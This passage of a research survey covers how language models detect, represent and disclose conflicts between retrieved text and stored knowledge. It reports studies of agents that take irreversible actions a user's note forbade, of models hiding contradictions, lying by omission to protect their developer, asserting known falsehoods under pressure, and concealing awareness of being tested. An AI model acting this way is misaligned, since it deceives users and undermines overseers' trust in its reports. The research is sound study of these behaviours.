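Models might resolve a conflict between two stored facts quite differently, since no passage is involved. Pham and colleagues created such conflicts by training four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on invented biographies. For 1,000 of the people described, the training data included two incompatible versions that named, for example, different universities. They also trained a twin of each model on only one version. In GPT-2 XL, both twins grew steadily more certain of the next word until layer 40 of 48, when the model trained on both versions became less certain again.

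They then copied attention outputs from the consistent twin into the conflicted model. The most effective layer was always among the last few, and copying its outputs changed the answer in 21 to 67% of cases for the invented biographies and 14 to 43% for real-world facts. Zhao and colleagues' edits for conflicts with a passage worked best in the middle layers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the consistent twin's last layers already contain the answer it is about to give. Copying their outputs can replace the answer without affecting any process that weighs the two facts against each other.

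Pham and colleagues also looked for a universal circuit, a fixed set of attention heads that handles conflicts whatever the fact. Some heads were among the strongest contributors in at least half of the conflicts, and copying only these changed 5 to 52% of answers about the invented people and 3 to 29% of answers about real-world facts. Copying 30 heads chosen separately for each conflict changed 68 to 98% of answers about the invented people and 35 to 61% of those about real-world facts. The researchers conclude that competing facts probably have separate circuits and that the stronger one determines the answer. However, the shared sets had only 5 to 27 heads, and the researchers acknowledge that a finer search could still find a common circuit.

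### Removing the conflict signal

No published study seems to have removed the signal of a context-memory conflict and then counted how often the model mentions the conflict. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) removed learned directions from the model's activations on prompts in which retrieved text conflicted with a procedure the model was supposed to follow, which improved the scores of the correct answers. It did not measure whether the model mentioned the conflict.

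Research on errors suggests that a signal can be easy to detect without affecting the model's behaviour. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected errors planted in the context of five models with an AUROC above 0.98, but it didn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that subtracting a probe's error direction improved accuracy by at most 4%, and strong steering made a 3-billion-parameter model worse.

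Other signals do affect behaviour. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested how Gemma 3 27B distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Corrupting the answer tokens almost eliminated this ability. Restoring the activations at just one position brought it back, and removing the information at another position severely disrupted it.

A similar test for knowledge conflicts could replace the conflict reading in a contradicting prompt with a typical reading from agreeing prompts:

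h′ = h − (u·h − c)u

Here u is the conflict direction scaled to length 1, and c is the average value of u·h for agreeing prompts. The test would need questions on which the model normally mentions the conflict, so that a loss of disclosure could be detected. It should also check any reasoning the model produces, as Luo and colleagues do for larger models, because a model may mention a conflict there but not in its answer.

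If the edit reduced disclosure much more than an equally large random edit did, but left the choice of source the same, the signal would probably affect disclosure directly. If the edit changed neither disclosure nor the choice of source, the direction might be a by-product that later layers ignore, or the model might hold the same information elsewhere. Training a new probe on the edited activations would help distinguish these two explanations, because the probe should still detect the conflict if another copy remained.

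## Conflicts that models can identify but do not mention

Luo and colleagues gave five current models documents that contradict facts the models reliably get right, and checked how often the answers mentioned the contradiction. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two with open weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B.

### Five frontier models and a confident false document

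Luo and colleagues took the facts from the health, psychology and economics questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. For each question, a language model picked the most plausible wrong option. A generator then wrote a confident passage supporting that option, without being told whether it was correct.

One question describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. He needs pericardiocentesis, which drains the sac around the heart. The false documents recommend thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. One of them is a LinkedIn post by an invented trauma surgeon, with 428 reactions.

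In the first experiment, the model read an encyclopaedia-style article of this kind and then the original question, and had to write a justification of two to four sentences before its answer. The experiment also included items from ConflictQA and FaithEval. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the justification explicitly mentioned a tension between the article's main claim and prior knowledge, and judged the model's reasoning separately.

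Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often, well ahead of the other four models. On every dataset except FaithEval, whose claims are often absurd, the models chose the document's answer more often than not. The psychology documents misled the models most and received the fewest flags.

Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can follow a false document. In silent adoption, which is more common, the model gives the document's answer without mentioning a conflict. In flagged adoption, it points out the conflict but still gives the document's answer. All five models were much more likely to give their stored answer when they flagged the conflict. This doesn't show that flagging protects a model from false documents, because a model that has already settled on its stored answer has to explain why it differs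 from the document.

The paper describes silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict, but its measurements don't establish this. The judge labels these cases from the justification alone, and Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. Some of their silent answers may therefore follow reasoning that mentions the conflict, which chat interfaces often hide from the user. Claude, however, flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning, so a reasoning trace that doesn't mention a conflict doesn't prove that the model missed it.

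A second experiment put the documents into ordinary requests. In the low-stakes version, a user wanted help expanding personal study notes on chest trauma, and in the high-stakes version, the user was updating an emergency department's protocol. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse, while GPT-5.4 usually did the work and corrected the claim. The stakes made little difference to how often models flagged the conflict.

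The document's plausibility mattered much more. The five models rated each document from 0 (impossible) to 3 (already true), and the researchers averaged the ratings. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, for which a user would need the warning most.

It's unclear in how many of the silent cases the model had registered a conflict. The models showed their knowledge by choosing a letter from a list of options, which is easier than recalling the right procedure while editing a protocol that nobody has questioned. The plausibility ratings also suggest that some conflicts went undetected, since a model that rates a false document as already true has apparently missed the error. But Luo and colleagues also found cases where a model rated a document as fully plausible and then objected when asked to use it, so a direct question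 can miss a conflict that the model raises during a task.

### Asking the model whether there is a conflict

The opposite pattern is more common when the conflict is between two instructions. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested five small to mid-sized models with prompts that assigned two opposing roles, such as buyer and seller or introvert and extravert, without saying which takes priority. The models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each pair of roles came with 20 tasks and one direct question about whether a single answer could satisfy both roles.

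The models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time when asked directly, but only 22% of their task responses explicitly mentioned it. The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always acknowledged the conflict when asked but rarely mentioned it during the tasks.

The difference between 72% and 22% somewhat overstates how often the models leave the conflict unmentioned. Another 36% of the task responses mentioned some tension without calling the roles incompatible, so 42% didn't acknowledge it at all. The direct question also suggests to the models that there may be a problem. Asking it about compatible roles would show how often they answer "incompatible" when there is no conflict.

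Failing to mention the conflict mattered because the models usually favoured one role. One role dominated in 45% of responses to the paired roles. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of those still leaned towards one role. With the buyer and seller, 62% of the apparent compromises favoured the buyer, and a user who had asked for both roles would have had trouble noticing.

These conflicts are between two parts of the prompt and don't involve stored facts. The study shows that a model can identify a conflict when asked about it, but not that it had already done so during the task, because the question may have prompted a comparison the model hadn't made before.

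### Agents that act without a word

Agents use tools such as a web search or a deployment command, and their output is often just the command. Pandey (2026) wrote 52 scenarios for *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* in which a stored note about the user contradicts an instruction file from the developer. For example, the note records that the user deploys software to one server address, while the file requires another. The user then simply asks the agent to start the deployment. This is an inter-context conflict, and Pandey treats neither source as correct.

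Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B completed 1,383 runs. The agent made a tool call in 887 of them, and in 876 of those (98.8%) it wrote no text. Across all runs, the agent named the conflict or justified its choice 5.1% of the time and stopped to ask the user 5.9% of the time. In the other 89%, it disclosed nothing. A keyword rule sorted the responses and probably missed a few disclosures in unusual wording.

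Pandey concludes that these agents had no text channel for reporting a contradiction. That may be true of GPT-OSS-20B, which never wrote any text alongside its 248 tool calls. The Llama models wrote text alongside 11 of their tool calls, so they could have explained a contradiction, although the format made this unlikely.

In 354 of the 506 runs where the agent did write some text, it still mentioned neither the contradiction nor the source it didn't follow. Most of the 506 were probably from scenarios about the format of the reply, such as a user who wants one-sentence confirmations and a file that requires a report of at least 300 words. A note about the conflict would have broken the one-sentence preference, so these runs are a poor test of what agents disclose when they have space.

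GPT-OSS-20B did stop to ask in 31 of its 79 text replies. That fell to 11 of 53 when the prompt said that the instruction file always takes precedence. An agent with a clear rule has less reason to ask. Worryingly, though, in scenarios where the user's note forbade an irreversible action and the file required it, the model took the action in 90% of runs with the rule, up from 28% without it.

In longer tasks, an agent has many chances to notice a conflict before it writes anything to the user. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Qwen3.5 models and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. For the web-search tasks, the researchers chose questions that the underlying model answered confidently but wrongly without tools, so that the search results might contradict the model's memory.

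A GPT-5 judge read everything before an agent's final message and decided whether the agent had recognised a conflict or a gap in its knowledge. It then read only the final message and decided whether it expressed any remaining uncertainty. Claude Code, an agent running on Sonnet 4.6, scored an F1 of 90% for recognition on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, but its wrong final answers often expressed no doubt. Across agents and tasks, the share of wrong answers that expressed uncertainty fell from about 38% where accuracy was low to under 10% where it was high.

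Some of these agents may no longer have been uncertain when they wrote their final messages. An agent can find contradictory evidence, believe the wrong source, and then be confident in its answer. If its final message omits the contradiction, the user still misses useful information, but the agent isn't hiding any uncertainty.

Sun and colleagues then added a short clause to the prompt, asking the agent to consider other readings of the evidence and to name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, another of their benchmarks, the share of wrong answers that expressed uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7% for GPT-5 and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Code. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

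These models can evidently express doubt, so inability doesn't explain most of their earlier silence. However, the measure covers only wrong answers. If the clause made GPT-5 hedge on everything, the figure would rise just as much, but users still couldn't tell which answers to distrust. There is no comparison with how often the agent hedges under the same prompt when its answer is right.

### Acknowledging a contradiction and giving bad advice anyway

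Disclosure would be less useful if models acknowledged a conflict and then ignored it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, tested whether models do this in four-turn conversations on health, finance, technical safety and the environment. Retrieved documents, some of them misleading, accumulated in the prompt over the conversation. The model had to reconcile the evidence in the third turn and make a recommendation in the fourth.

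The main experiments used four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged the contradiction most often, in 51% of conversations, and also gave dangerous advice most often, in 67%. Mistral-7B acknowledged it in 12% and gave dangerous advice in 18%. Four models that differ in many other ways can't establish much, so the comparison within each model is more informative. Within each model, the rate of dangerous advice differed by less than 10 percentage points between conversations with and without an acknowledgement.

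The measurements behind this finding are poor. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, judged whether the advice was dangerous, and its agreement with human raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It labelled 41% of a sample of 194 responses as dangerous, while the human raters labelled 15%, mainly because it misclassified careful discussions of risk as bad advice. A keyword search identified the acknowledgements, and the word "however" alone accounted for 41 to 68% of them.

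Poor measurement is a particular problem for a finding of no relationship, because random labels would be unrelated however the models behaved. The result therefore depends on the human labels that Yu and colleagues collected for 450 pairs of responses. Two annotators agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.66 for danger and 0.71 for acknowledgement. By their labels, the gap in danger between conversations with and without an acknowledgement was between −2.2 and +1.3 percentage points in all four models.

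This is decent evidence that acknowledging the contradiction didn't make the advice safer. But annotators rated only about 6% of Mistral-7B's responses as dangerous, and with so few cases it would be easy to miss a moderate effect. The finding that the problem gets worse with model size is also based on few conversations. Among the Qwen2.5 conversations that acknowledged the contradiction, annotators rated the final advice as dangerous in 33% at 1.5 billion parameters and 91% at 32 billion.

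Yu and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations from the third turn to predict whether the advice in the fourth would be dangerous. The probe's best accuracy was 0.645, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They take this as evidence that the model represents the danger but doesn't use the information.

However, the probe was most accurate at layer 0, before the network has done much processing, and got worse in deeper layers. The conflict signal in the Llama models, by contrast, starts at chance. A probe that works at layer 0 may well be detecting the wording of the conversation, such as which of the six scenarios it belongs to. Its labels also came from the unreliable judge and marked dangerous advice rather than conflict. The probe therefore adds very little evidence to the behavioural result.

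In a comparison of 50 dangerous and 50 safe answers, the model's attention to words such as "conflicting" and "inconsistent" from the earlier turn was two to four times as high while it wrote the dangerous ones. The model hadn't simply lost track of the contradiction, although attention to a word doesn't reveal what the model does with it.

### Three meanings of "noticing"

Researchers use words like "awareness" and "detection" for different measurements. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, for example, "conflict awareness" means that a linear classifier can separate the hidden states. Yu and colleagues count a contradiction as detected when the model's reply contains certain words.

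Information about the conflict may be decodable (a probe can read it from the activations), affect behaviour (the model would act differently without it), or be reportable (the model can state it in words), and each of these is a separate claim.

| Evidence | Decodable? | Affects behaviour? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict probes (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | Not shown | Not tested |
| Steering with two documents (Assefa and Cho) | Yes | Yes for the choice of document, less clearly for disclosure | In about a third of answers, when told to disclose |
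| False and true documents (Luo and colleagues) | Not tested | Yes | In about a third of answers, unprompted |
| Opposing roles (Lee and colleagues) | Not tested | Not isolated | 72% when asked, 22% unprompted |
| Misleading documents over several turns (Yu and colleagues) | Only a weak prediction of danger | No clear effect on the advice | In 12 to 51% of conversations, when asked to reconcile |

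Probe studies show at most that the conflict is decodable, and only edits to the activations can show that a particular signal affects behaviour.

Behaviour alone can still show that the conflict affects the model. Luo and colleagues ran the same requests with documents that defended the correct answer instead of a false one. Models carried out the requests much more often with these documents and flagged a conflict much less often. The same procedure produced both kinds of document, so the falsehood itself probably caused most of the difference, but the comparison doesn't show which activations were involved.

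The three claims are not cumulative. A model can report a conflict that has no effect on its choice, as in flagged adoption, and a conflict could change an answer without the model being able to report it. For instance, a mismatch with memory might make a model trust a passage slightly less, and the model might then explain its answer in some other way.

As with the opposing roles, a model that explains the contradiction when asked may have identified it only then. To show that the model had already represented the conflict, researchers would need activations recorded during its first answer.

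Nobody seems to have made all three measurements on the same prompts. Two of the models that Luo and colleagues tested have open weights, and Qwen3.6-27B is small enough for ordinary probing. Researchers could train a conflict probe on it and apply the probe to the cases where the model followed a false document without mentioning the conflict. If those cases scored as high as the ones where the model did mention it, failure to detect the conflict would be an unlikely explanation for the omission.

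### When a probe knows more than the answer shows

Researchers were comparing probes with model outputs well before they used such comparisons to study knowledge conflicts. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) examined cases where a truthfulness probe was more accurate than the model's own answers, which some people had taken as a sign that models lie. It found that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions, not from confident knowledge left out of the models' answers.

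In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced where such information gets lost. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, although only half of the conclusions were valid. Yet a probe on the model's middle layers separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on types of argument absent from the probe's training data.

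It would be easy to conclude that the model knew the right answers and kept them to itself. But most of the information had reached the output. Before a model picks a word, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The margin between the two possible answers is

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

and the model says YES whenever m is above zero. The margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The trouble was that all the margins were far above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. If valid conclusions typically had a margin of 9 and invalid ones a margin of 7, the model would say YES to both, although a cut-off at 8 would tell them apart.

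Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because they shifted the margins back to near zero. The probe added even less in larger Qwen3 models. Its lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion.

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to diagnose why an answer is uninformative. If the probe and the margin both do well, the cut-off is in the wrong place. If only the probe does well, the information exists but doesn't reach the output, which they call concealment, though the term doesn't imply intent. If neither does well, there is probably nothing to recover. The method doesn't find hidden knowledge on every task. On one that required tracking an ant through a long series of moves, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54.

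Researchers could make the same comparison for disclosure by measuring how likely the model is to begin a sentence that flags a conflict. Suppose this probability is 2% after contradicting passages and 0.1% after agreeing ones. The model would almost never disclose a conflict, but the conflict would have made disclosure 20 times as likely, so the signal would have reached the output. If the probability were 0.1% in both cases while a probe still detected the conflict, the signal would have been lost before reaching the output.

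Disclosure is harder to measure than a choice between YES and NO, because a model can flag a conflict in many ways and at any point in its answer. Villuri and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. When Qwen3-8B could answer freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, and its accuracy fell below the 4-billion-parameter model's.

### Why a model might stay silent

The simplest explanation for a model not mentioning a conflict is that it never detected one. This probably explains many of the omissions with plausible documents in the study by Luo and colleagues, but not the cases where the model mentions the conflict in its reasoning and leaves it out of its answer.

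The signal may also exist but have no connection to whatever produces the report. A network could learn to detect mismatches because doing so helps it adjust how much it relies on the prompt, without learning to report them. Assefa and Cho's finding that the disclosure signal is weaker than the source signal, at least in very small models, is consistent with this. But this explanation fits GPT-5 poorly, because adding one clause to the prompt took it from almost never expressing uncertainty to doing so in most of its wrong answers.

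That result fits better with training that favours direct answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary benchmarks and training penalise a model for saying "I don't know", while a confident guess has some chance of earning credit. The same pressure could discourage models from mentioning conflicts, because a warning about a document earns no credit if the grader checks only the final answer. Comparing the same model before and after this kind of training would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the conflict signal should be about as strong in both versions, but the later version should mention conflicts less often.

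The output format can also keep models from mentioning a conflict, most obviously when an agent sends only a command. Pandey's agents could be retested with an optional notes field in every tool call. If they filled it in when the sources disagreed and left it empty otherwise, the format would have been the main obstacle. The format can't be the main obstacle in the multiple-choice experiment by Luo and colleagues, where the models had two to four sentences to mention the conflict, though the tight limit may still have led them to leave it out.

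| Explanation | Conflict probe on silent answers | Probability of a flagging sentence | Change that should increase disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never registered the conflict | Near chance | Same after agreeing and contradicting passages | Having the model recall the fact first |
| No link from signal to report | High | Same after both | Training on examples of disclosure |
| Training favours direct answers | High | Higher after contradicting passages, but still low | An instruction to mention conflicts |
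| No room in the format | High | Higher once the model can write text | A notes field |
| Concealment | High | Depends on who will read the answer | Removing the reason to hide the conflict |

Several of these could be true at once, and they may vary by model. The instruction test is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because an instruction to look for conflicts may lead the model to make a comparison it would otherwise have skipped. Recording the probe's score with and without the instruction would separate this effect from the instruction's effect on what the model reports. If the score was already high without the instruction, then the instruction changed the model's output rather than its internal detection of the conflict.

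Showing that a model is concealing a conflict requires the strongest evidence, because concealment means omitting the conflict to keep the reader from learning about it. If a model mentions a conflict in its reasoning but not in its answer, that is weak evidence, since the model may have left out the conflict because it seemed unimportant. Stronger evidence would be a model that mentions the conflict to some audiences but not others, such as to a developer but not to a customer who asks the same question and has the same use for the answer.

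The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a suggestive test in which Anthropic told its model Claude that it could use a search tool whose results the user wouldn't see, and then planted fake results. The post says that Claude sometimes lied by omission on matters concerning Anthropic, and it quotes the company as calling this the most concerning single example of deception-related behaviour from the model's training. Claude may have omitted the results to protect Anthropic, but it might also have done so because it suspected they were fake. Both motives would produce the same answer, so we can't tell from the text alone which was at work.

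Instructions can also keep a model from mentioning a conflict. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models and more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false. In such cases, the motive for hiding the conflict may be the operator's rather than the model's.

Developers can check internal signals that outside researchers can't see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a related case, in which a model internally represents that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The company inhibited those representations, repeated its behavioural audits, and estimated how often the model was aware of being tested without mentioning it. The same method would apply to contradictory documents. If the internal signal of conflict were high while the model's answer left the contradiction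 out, that would rule out the model having missed it. To show concealment, the researchers would also have to find that the model's silence changed with what it stood to gain from it.

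## Using the signal to abstain or warn the user

A conflict probe could help a user even if the conflict is never mentioned in the model's answer, because an ordinary program can read the probe's score and add a warning. The program's developer has to choose what to score, where to read the activations, how high a score should trigger an action, and what that action should be.

### From a score to a response

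A probe can score the whole prompt at once or each sentence of the passage separately. Zhao and colleagues' probe scores the whole prompt, which takes almost no extra compute but doesn't show which sentence contradicts the model's memory. Scoring sentences separately shows the user where to look but creates more chances for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags 10% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, a passage of ten harmless sentences has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of setting off at least one alarm.

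The best layer differs between models, so it needs choosing separately for each.

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a justified warning is worth B to the user and a needless one costs C. If p is the probability of a conflict, a warning is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of a justified warning (B) is four times the harm of a needless one (C), the program should warn whenever p, the probability that a warning is justified, exceeds 0.2. The usual cut-off of 0.5 makes sense only if B and C are equal.

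This rule assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, and they usually aren't. Most conflict probes are trained on equal numbers of conflicting and agreeing prompts, so their scores are too high when conflicts are rare. If 5% of real prompts contain a conflict, correcting a score means multiplying its odds by 0.05/0.95. A score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) then becomes a probability of only 32%. A new subject can shift the scores further, as may have happened when Bae and colleagues moved their probes from factual questions to code.

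The program can also vary its response with the conflict score. A moderate score could trigger a further check, such as a second search, which takes time but doesn't interrupt the user. A higher score could trigger a warning. Abstention is the most drastic response, and the score alone rarely justifies it.

### Why a conflict score suits warnings better than abstention

A conflict score doesn't show whether the passage or the model's memory is right, since the passage may be false or the memory out of date. A program that declined to answer whenever the score was high would therefore often withhold a correct answer that one of the two contained.

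Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, express the problem with Bayes' rule. When the passage and the model disagree,

log odds that the passage is the right one = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the evidence

The prior odds depend on how often passages are right in this setting, compared with the model's memory. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the passage is right than if the memory is right. A score that is equally probable in both cases has a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so it doesn't change the log odds.

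One test used the measure from AdaCAD, an earlier method that compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the measure was somewhat higher for a wrong passage than for a right one on the same question. But it was not useful for deciding whether to trust the model's memory. Among wrong passages, it averaged 0.375 when the model could answer correctly from memory and 0.367 when it couldn't.

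The proof doesn't strictly apply to a trained probe, because a probe isn't a symmetric formula like AdaCAD's. But the probe's training labels record only whether the sources disagree. If a probe did learn to predict which source was right, the most likely reason would be that nearly all the conflicting passages in its training data were false. It would then make mistakes on passages about facts that have changed since the model was trained.

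In practice the two sources may be about equally reliable. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten passages from Google Search for each of 1,000 questions. They found a conflict between memory and the passages in 19.2% of cases. Memory was right in 47.4% of these and the passages in 52.6%. Compared with always following the passages, abstaining on all 192 conflicts would have avoided about 91 wrong answers and lost about 101 right ones. A warning that gave both answers would have included the right one every time. (The two shares add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out conflicts in which both sources were wrong.)

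Whether to abstain depends on q, the probability that the best available answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs w and abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile when

q > w / (1 + w)

Pham Van and Tran use w = 1, so their system answers when q is above 50%. For medical advice, where a wrong answer might do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold would be 90%. At the 52.6% in the Google sample, abstaining is better once a wrong answer does about 11% more harm than a right one does good. Abstaining can be reasonable, but deciding when to do so requires an estimate of q, which a conflict score doesn't provide.

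To estimate q, Pham Van and Tran have the model write down relevant facts before it answers. They repeat this six times, on the assumption that a model states what it knows more consistently than what it guesses. A small classifier then estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is right. The operator supplies π, the share of passages expected to be right, and the program adjusts every answer that comes from the passage:

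logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25

Here logit P is the logarithm of P/(1 − P), and 0.25 is the share of correct passages in the classifier's training data. An answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 if three quarters of passages are correct, and falls to 0.25 if only a tenth are. In the second case, the program abstains unless another candidate's probability is above 0.5.

On the researchers' own benchmark, GRACE, their method scored 45.3 points with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared with 29.4 for the best rival method. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The probabilities were poorly calibrated on new material. On ClashEval, a collection of mostly altered documents, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave answers an average probability of 0.49 of being right when only 18% were, so an operator who relied on these probabilities would abstain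 far too rarely.

### ProbeRAG

ProbeRAG, introduced in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, is the most developed use of a conflict probe. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of retrieved documents.) GPT-4o first splits the retrieved text into single-fact statements, and a small embedding model keeps the ten closest in meaning to the question. The answering model then processes each statement, and a probe classifies the resulting hidden state.

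This probe is a small three-layer neural network, not a linear classifier. The researchers trained it on 1,000 examples from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge that contains both the original and the changed facts. The program treats any statement that scores above 0.5 as a conflict and puts markers around it.

| Model the probe reads | MQuAKE | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD |
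|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97.3% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.5% | 82.8% | 84.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 0.3 | 98.4% | 87.4% | 88.8% | 82.6% |

The probe works on data it wasn't trained on, but errors are at least four times as common on the other three benchmarks as on MQuAKE.

In the last stage, the researchers fine-tune the answering model to attend to the marked statements. They minimise

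L = (1 − λ) L_answer + λ L_attention

where L_answer is the ordinary training loss and L_attention is the average of 1 − α_ij. Here α_ij is the attention that token i pays to a marked token j at or before it. They set λ to 0.1 and trained on 13,500 examples from ConFiQA, which consists mainly of passages that contradict what models know. Much larger values of λ made the answers worse, because the model then neglected the question and the rest of the passage.

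The main tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These are the F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which measure overlap with the answer the benchmark expects:

| Version | FaithEval | ConFiQA, several conflicts | ConFiQA, simple questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the full passage | 66.9 | 28.0 | 58.5 | 64.5 |
| ProbeRAG | 74.4 | 89.2 | 93.1 | 68.4 |
| Without splitting and filtering | 62.1 | 81.1 | 88.5 | 59.2 |
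| Without the probe | 61.7 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 58.1 |
| Without the attention loss | 61.5 | 83.8 | 87.5 | 58.2 |

The gains on ConFiQA are very large, but most of them don't depend on the probe. With several conflicts, the score rises by 61 points, and 53 of those remain when the probe is removed. Fine-tuning on similar examples probably accounts for much of that remaining gain. The probe matters more on FaithEval and SQuAD, which weren't part of the training data. On both, the system does worse than the original model if any of the three components is missing.

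Better detection also improved the answers. In a comparison of probes, the F1 score was 61.7 with no probe, 60.3 with a random one, 74.4 with the standard probe and 76.3 with a larger one trained on 5,000 examples.

ProbeRAG uses these signals to make the model follow the passage. In one FaithEval example, the question is what will most likely result from testing how different building designs withstand an earthquake. The model associates such tests with safety, but according to the passage, their main benefit is faster construction. ProbeRAG flags two statements about construction speed, directs the model's attention to them, and answers that buildings will be built faster, which the benchmark counts as correct. The user doesn't learn that the passage is odd or that the model would otherwise have given a more sensible answer.

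That behaviour suits a company that wants answers from its own current manuals, because the main danger there is that the model will rely on outdated stored knowledge. On the open web it could do harm, since the most surprising claims would get the most weight.

A developer could keep the first two stages and show the marked statements to the user instead of fine-tuning the model, so the user would see which claims conflict with the model's stored knowledge. But with ten statements per question, false alarms would accumulate as described above. The splitting also takes much more compute than the probe, and using Llama3-8B for it instead of GPT-4o lowered the FaithEval score from 74.4 to 70.3.

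### Why most warnings could be wrong

A detector that looks accurate on a balanced test set can give mostly false warnings in use. Suppose a service handles 10,000 queries, 5% of which contain a conflict, and its probe flags 90% of the conflicts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the other queries (its specificity). The probe gives 450 correct warnings on the 500 conflicts and 950 false warnings on the other 9,500 queries, so only 32% of its 1,400 warnings are correct.

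In general, if b is the share of queries with a conflict, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the precision of the warnings is

precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

To reach 80% precision with the same sensitivity, the service could afford one false alarm for every four true ones. That is about 112 false alarms in 9,500 queries, a rate of 1.2% instead of 10%. The table repeats the calculation for rarer conflicts and for the 19.2% found with Google Search:

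| Queries with a conflict | True alarms | False alarms | Correct warnings | False-alarm rate needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% | 1.2% |
| 19.2% | 1,728 | 808 | 68% | 5.3% |

The 19.2% may be higher than in ordinary use, because the sample included questions about obscure entities and biomedicine, and about 70% of the retrieved passages didn't directly contain the answer.

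A correct warning also shows only that the passage and the model's memory disagree. If memory were right in 47.4% of conflicts, as in that sample, the passage would be wrong in about 213 of the 450 correct warnings in the 5% example. Only 15% of all warnings would then involve a wrong passage.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the probe miss more conflicts. AUROC doesn't show how many more, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no service would use. It would be more useful to report the share of conflicts a probe catches while flagging 1% of agreeing prompts. Measuring that share takes a large test set, since 1,000 agreeing prompts would produce only about ten false alarms.

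Adding a second check may be easier than building a near-perfect probe. Suppose the service sends its 1,400 flagged queries to another detector that also has 90% sensitivity and specificity. If the two detectors' errors are independent, 405 true alarms and 95 false alarms remain, so 81% of the warnings are correct. Only 14% of queries need the second check. Two probes on the same activations would tend to make the same errors, though, so the second check should use different information, such as a newly retrieved document.

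### Readable signals that don't lead to abstention

Models often don't act on their own internal signals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on the two groups. The model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, which included predictions and matters of opinion.

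The model also declined 27% of the answerable questions, so its refusals had a balanced accuracy of about 49%, no better than guessing. It is suspicious that the refusals were so unrelated to whether the questions were answerable, and some of the response labels may be wrong because a 3-billion-parameter model assigned them. The probe's score may also be too high. The answerable questions came from existing trivia and question-answering collections and the unanswerable ones didn't, so the probe could partly be detecting the difference in style.

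Basu, Patel and colleagues found a similar gap in a medical task in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model identified only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) in its written answers.

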